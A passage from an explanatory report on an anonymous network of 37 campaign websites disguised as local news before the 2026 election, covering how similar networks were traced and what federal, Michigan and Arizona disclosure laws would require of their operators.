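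Evidence pointing to Forward Majority took about two and a half years to emerge, and the best of it came from the company's second site. If the operator of the 37 sites builds another network for a later election, a mistake in that network may reveal who is behind this one.

### Metric Media and the financial disclosures

Metric Media's funding became public mainly through records its customers had to file. CJR's *The nonprofits and PACs that spent $14 million* (2024) traced about 25 payments made to the conservative network in 2021 and 2022. The total was nearly nine times the $1.6 million researchers had found before the 2022 midterms.

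Much of the increase came from nonprofits, which paid about three quarters of the $14 million. Nearly $5 million of that came from a foundation inside the network and went to the network's own companies, so the total overstates how much outside money came in. Political action committees report their spending almost immediately, but nonprofits' tax returns (Form 990s) become public only one to two years later. If a nonprofit paid for the 37 sites in September 2026, the payment might not become public until late 2027 or 2028.

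This method worked because the researchers knew which companies to look for. One of the largest payments, $4.6 million, went to Salvo Page for "research & consulting". Nobody could have linked the payment to local news websites from that description alone. Salvo Page shared an address with two other companies in the network, and Brian Timpone, who signed its formation papers, was an executive at several companies in the network.

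Bot Mutiny names no company behind the 37 sites, so reporters don't yet have a name to search for in the filings. They could instead look for payments to digital consultants around September 15 from the groups that supported McCann and Mendoza. But descriptions such as "media consulting" are too vague to identify a website, and the cost of 37 simple sites would be hard to spot among a super PAC's ordinary expenses. A person who paid for the sites privately might not appear in the filings.

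The technical methods used to investigate Metric Media could also help identify a company behind the 37 sites. CJR described combining public records with commercial tools that show which websites have shared a server or software. VisionHeight sells software for this kind of search, so its analysts have probably already tried it. Investigators could use a shared server to connect the 37 sites to a consultant's ordinary website, then look for the consultant's name among the payments in the filings. This would work only if the operator had used the same server for other clients.

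### Lincoln Media and the privacy policies

Some operators name themselves where few readers will look. ISD found the name Lincoln Media deep in the privacy policies of a handful of conservative local news sites, including the Angeleno and the Keystone Courier, according to The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* The company behind the Democratic lookalikes of 2022 was easier to find, because the sites named it on their "About Us" pages, as Axios reported.

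The California Courier, which had spent more than $80,000 on Facebook promotion since 2021, did not disclose an owner. The Markup found indirect signs of a link to Lincoln Media. One of the Courier's writers described himself on social media as a "content creator" for the Lincoln Media Foundation, and the Courier's Facebook page promoted a documentary about the Palisades fire in Los Angeles one hour after the foundation announced it. Neither the Courier nor the Lincoln organisations answered requests for comment.

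NPR reviewed the 37 sites and could not identify the operator, so their privacy policies, if they have any, probably do not name one. The policies of the sites that VisionHeight later found in at least eight more states are also worth checking, because an operator who is careful on one site may be careless on another. A policy that names nobody could still help if it contained an email address or an unusual sentence that also appeared on another website. Named writers and a Facebook page provided the clues that connected the Courier to Lincoln Media, but Bot Mutiny mentions neither for the network.

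The Lincoln Media Foundation has ties to the Lincoln Club, a donor organisation in Orange County, California, that passes money from anonymous donors to conservative candidates and causes. Readers who traced a Lincoln Media site through its privacy policy would learn which organisation published it, but not who funded it.

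## Did the operator have to disclose itself?

Renée DiResta told NPR that the ethical course was to disclose who funded the sites, or at least to indicate that they were "a linked effort," according to Bot Mutiny. She objected to the disguise, not to writing for chatbots. Patrick Warren was commenting on how new the practice was when he placed the sites in a long history of disguised advertising. Their views barely conflict, since an old practice can still be deceptive and Warren's quoted remark doesn't defend this one.

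Naming the funder, as DiResta suggested, would have let voters judge the motive behind an article. Her other suggestion, a line saying that the sites belonged together, would have kept the funder private but let readers know not to count the Kalamazoo Beacon and Sean McCann's opinion site as two independent voices. It is hard to think of a good reason to leave that line out. People who write about politics sometimes have good reason to hide their names, but that hardly justifies inventing a newsroom.

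The legal duty to disclose is narrower than the ethical one and depends heavily on who paid. No ruling on the network is known, so how the law applies to it is a matter of analysis.

### Federal rules for websites

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces campaign finance law in races for Congress and the presidency. It calls a "paid for by" notice a disclaimer. Political committees, which include campaigns, party committees and super PACs, must put one on all their public websites, whatever the content, according to the FEC's *Public communications*.

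Everyone else needs a notice only on certain broadcast, cable and satellite messages, and on any "public communication" that asks for money or expressly advocates a candidate's election or defeat. Public communications include newspapers, billboards and mass mailings. Online, they include only messages that someone pays to place on another person's website, app or advertising platform. Someone who is not a political committee can therefore urge people to vote for a House candidate on their own website without naming a sponsor, but would need a notice to run the same message as a Facebook advertisement.

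Express advocacy is a message that "unmistakably urges the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate." The opinion sites seem to meet this definition because they urged people to vote for a named person. The Beacon's stories about McCann's policies and legislative record probably do not. Johnson found the sentence "Candidate X is the stronger choice" repeated across the network. It is harder to classify because it recommends a candidate without telling anyone to vote.

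Reporting money to the FEC is a separate duty. An independent expenditure pays for express advocacy that nobody has coordinated with a candidate or party. The definition is not limited to public communications, so an opinion site might need a spending report even if it needs no notice. The FEC's *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 5* sets out when people and groups other than political committees must file:

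- They file a quarterly report once they have spent more than $250 on an election in a calendar year.
- They report within 48 hours when the total reaches $10,000, up to the 20th day before the election.
- After that, until 24 hours before election day, they report within 24 hours when the total reaches $1,000.

Each report lists who was paid, the amount, the purpose and the candidate supported, according to the FEC's *24-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*. The thresholds apply to each race separately, so a person could spend $250 on each of the ten House races, or $2,500 in all, without reporting any of it, and ten simple opinion sites could easily cost less than that.

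### The press exemption

A media organisation's spending on news stories, commentary and editorials does not count as a contribution or an expenditure. The FEC's *Internet communications and activity* (2006) extended this exemption to outlets that exist only online, and bloggers can qualify too. Outlets owned by a party, political committee or candidate cannot claim the exemption.

Political bias does not disqualify an outlet from the media exemption. In a complaint about the blog DailyKos, the complainant argued that entries supporting candidates were free advertising and that the FEC should regulate the site as a political committee. The FEC disagreed and placed DailyKos "squarely within the media exemption." The Beacon's support for McCann would therefore not be enough to exclude it.

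The Beacon would still have a weaker claim than DailyKos because it covered only one candidate and its operator set it up seven weeks before the election. The FEC describes the exempt material as "bona fide" news stories, and commissioners could reasonably doubt that the Beacon's articles qualified. Star Spangled Media, the company behind earlier Democratic lookalikes, thought press status was worth seeking.

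But the exemption would be of limited use to the network. A super PAC could not claim it for a site it owned, and an operator that was not a political committee would not need a notice on its site. The exemption would be most useful to a company or nonprofit that had spent more than $250 on an opinion site and wanted to avoid reporting the spending.

### If a super PAC paid

A super PAC would have had to put a notice on both kinds of site, whether or not they contained express advocacy. According to the FEC's *Advertising and disclaimers*, the notice must be "clear and conspicuous." It must give the payer's full name and a street address, telephone number or web address, and state that no candidate authorised the message. NPR could not identify the operator, so the sites evidently had no such notice. If a super PAC ran them, it very probably broke the rule.

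Registering the domain names to a contractor would probably not have let the super PAC avoid disclosure. The super PAC would then have paid to place articles on another person's website, which would make the articles public communications. Political committees must include a notice on all their public communications.

The super PAC would report its spending on the two kinds of site differently. Instructions from the FEC (2016) require committees to itemise independent expenditures on Schedule E, so money for Mendoza's opinion site should appear there as spending in support of Mendoza. Money for a candidate news site without express advocacy could appear among the committee's other costs, without naming a candidate. Super PACs also file 48-hour and 24-hour reports when their spending reaches certain thresholds, but these websites might have cost too little to reach them.

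If an operator planned the sites with a campaign, its spending could also count as a forbidden gift to the candidate. Some groups have relied on an "internet exemption" to work with campaigns on unpaid online posts. According to McCoy (2024), in *FEC to Reconsider Regulation of Free Online Political Advocacy*, a decision that year cast doubt on which of the costs behind such posts the exemption covered, and the FEC had to reconsider the case. A super PAC that planned the Beacon with McCann's staff would have been relying on unsettled law, as well as leaving out the notice.

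### If a campaign paid a consultant

A campaign committee is a political committee too, so a site it paid a consultant to build would need a notice naming the campaign. In May 2025 the FEC reminded committees to put notices on their "official" websites (*Official committee website disclaimers*, 2025). A campaign might argue that its official site is the one with the candidate's name on it, and that the Beacon was the consultant's own publication.

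That argument would conflict with the rule on paid placement. If the consultant owned the Beacon, the campaign had paid to put articles on someone else's website and would still need a notice. The FEC's exemption for volunteers would not cover the consultant, because it applies only to unpaid work. The campaign would also have to report its payments to the consultant.

The result could be different if a nonprofit that was not a political committee hired the consultant. On websites the nonprofit owned, neither the news articles nor the opinion articles would need a notice. If the consultant owned the websites and charged the nonprofit to publish there, the opinion articles would need a notice because they would be express advocacy placed for a fee, but the news articles probably would not. The duty to disclose could depend on who owned the domain name, and a registrar's privacy service can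 hide the owner's identity.

### If a private person did it alone

Unpaid individuals can do almost anything online to influence a federal election. The FEC's 2006 guidance allows them to create and host websites and pay a "nominal fee" for one, with or without a campaign's knowledge. They do not have to register or file reports. A group of volunteers does not become a political committee even by spending more than $1,000 on such activity.

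A volunteer could therefore have built all ten candidate news sites and all ten opinion sites, asked the campaigns for material, and published everything anonymously. The main uncertainty is whether the cost would count as "nominal," because the FEC's guidance gives no dollar figure. Even without the exemption, under the ordinary rules, the volunteer would need no notice on their own websites and would have to report independent spending only if it exceeded $250 in a race.

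Federal disclosure requirements were therefore strictest for the kinds of organisation that NPR contacted and weakest for an unknown individual. The missing notices are slight evidence that the operator was not a campaign or super PAC, since one that followed the rules would have named itself. But an operator willing to create a fake newspaper might also ignore a disclosure rule.

These rules also don't depend on whether a website pretends to be a local news outlet. The opinion sites made their purpose much clearer than the Beacon did, but they were more likely to trigger a reporting duty because they urged people to vote.

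### Michigan and Arizona

State law matters mainly for the network's coverage of state and local candidates. The FEC says a message that concerns only federal candidates does not have to follow state or local disclaimer laws. Michigan's rules are therefore unlikely to govern the notice on the Beacon, but they could apply to the Wolverine State Report's articles about city council candidates.

Michigan's disclosure rules for websites are stricter than the federal rules. The *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* requires the payer's name on printed matter, paid radio and television advertisements, and some recorded telephone calls. A Michigan Department of State regulation, *Printed material or other campaign media; identification or disclaimer; exemption*, extends this requirement to "any other medium used for campaign purposes." The Michigan Bureau of Elections' manual, *Michigan Campaign Finance*,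 applies the requirement to websites that contain express advocacy, such as "vote for," "elect," "support" or "defeat."

Michigan requires an individual acting alone to put a notice on a website that contains express advocacy, but not on a printed leaflet. The volunteer who owed no federal disclosure could therefore break state law by publishing "vote for" a council candidate online without a name and address. A knowing violation can bring a fine of up to $1,000, up to 93 days in jail, or both. If the Wolverine State Report described the candidates' positions without urging a vote, it needed no notice. Bot Mutiny does not quote the site's articles, so it is unclear whether the site needed one.

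An operator could also challenge the disclosure duty itself. The Act's section on notices does not mention websites, and it exempts independent individuals from its rule on printed matter. A court might have to decide whether the regulation and the manual can require more of a website than the Act requires of a pamphlet.

Michigan's laws on AI in election material do not cover written articles, even those written entirely by AI. The *Michigan Campaign Finance Act* requires a label on paid political advertisements that contain an AI-generated image, audio or video, with a fine of at most $250 for a first violation. The *Michigan Election Law* restricts AI-generated images, audio and video that falsely show a person saying or doing something, if someone distributes them within 90 days of an election to harm a candidate. The network appeared within that period, but its articles were text and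 mostly promoted candidates. An AI-generated photograph in one of them could raise further questions, though the label would still be required only in a paid advertisement.

Michigan is one of 30 states that regulate AI in election material, and by July 2026 its law had been used only once, when a state Senate candidate sued over a false portrayal (Jackson, 2026, *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it*). The Elias Law Group, a law firm, has pointed out that federal law may prevent Michigan from applying its AI rules to federal campaigns.

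Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, told Jackson that lawmakers should regulate deception no matter what technology produced it. That approach would suit this network better than an AI law, because a rule against undisclosed campaign sites posing as newsrooms could cover the Beacon without anyone having to prove whether a language model or a volunteer wrote its stories.

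Arizona is more lenient toward individuals acting alone. The Arizona Legislature's *Advertising and fundraising disclosure statements* requires anyone "other than an individual" who pays for a political advertisement to name the payer and say whether a candidate authorised it. Political action committees must also name the three committees that gave them the most. FindLaw's *Advertising and fundraising disclosure statements* lists exceptions including bumper stickers, published books and documentary films.

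Mendoza was running for Congress, so Arizona's notice requirement probably did not apply to sites that covered only that race. Any state rule on AI-generated material would raise the same question about federal law as Michigan's. Arizona's rules would matter more for state or local candidates, but Bot Mutiny does not mention any in the network.

### Enforcement and filing dates

The FEC could not have punished a violation during the campaign. It needs four of its six commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty, and it had only two. The FEC's *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), a court filing, dates the shortage from May 1, 2025. The agency could not issue advisory opinions either, so an operator unsure about the rules had no way to get a formal answer before the election.

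The FEC's guidance was also out of date. On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on how much parties could spend in coordination with their candidates. The FEC added a warning to its page on notices and said it would revise the page once it had a quorum. The case was about spending limits, so a party committee that built websites with a candidate's campaign would presumably still have to put its name on them.

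By December the FEC had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). About a third were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. A Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees along party lines on December 1 (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*), and the full Senate was expected to vote on them on December 7.

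Confirmation would give the FEC four members, two from each party, so every investigation would need a unanimous vote. Critics have long complained that the commissioners deadlock along party lines. But the FEC would have time to investigate the network, because the five-year limit on any violations from September 2026 would run until September 2031.

The FEC's staff continued to publish financial reports while it had no quorum. For political committees that file quarterly, the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports* gives these deadlines:

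| Spending period | Report due |
|---|---|
| July 1–September 30, 2026 | October 15, 2026 |
| October 1–14 | October 22 |
| October 15–November 23 | December 3 |
| November 24–December 31 | January 31, 2027 |

A PAC that spent nothing on the general election between October 1 and 14 could skip the October 22 report and cover those two weeks in its December 3 report. PACs that normally file monthly also had to file on December 3, according to the FEC's *Pre- and Post-General Reports (2026)*.

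If a political committee that files quarterly paid for the domain names on September 15, the payment should have appeared in its October 15 report, two weeks before NPR published its story. Spending on the articles through the election should have been public by December 3. Reports of independent expenditures are the best place to look, because they name the candidate and whoever received the money. Finding nothing would not rule anyone out, because a small operator may have had nothing to report, and a committee that left its name off the websites might also have left the payment out of its reports.
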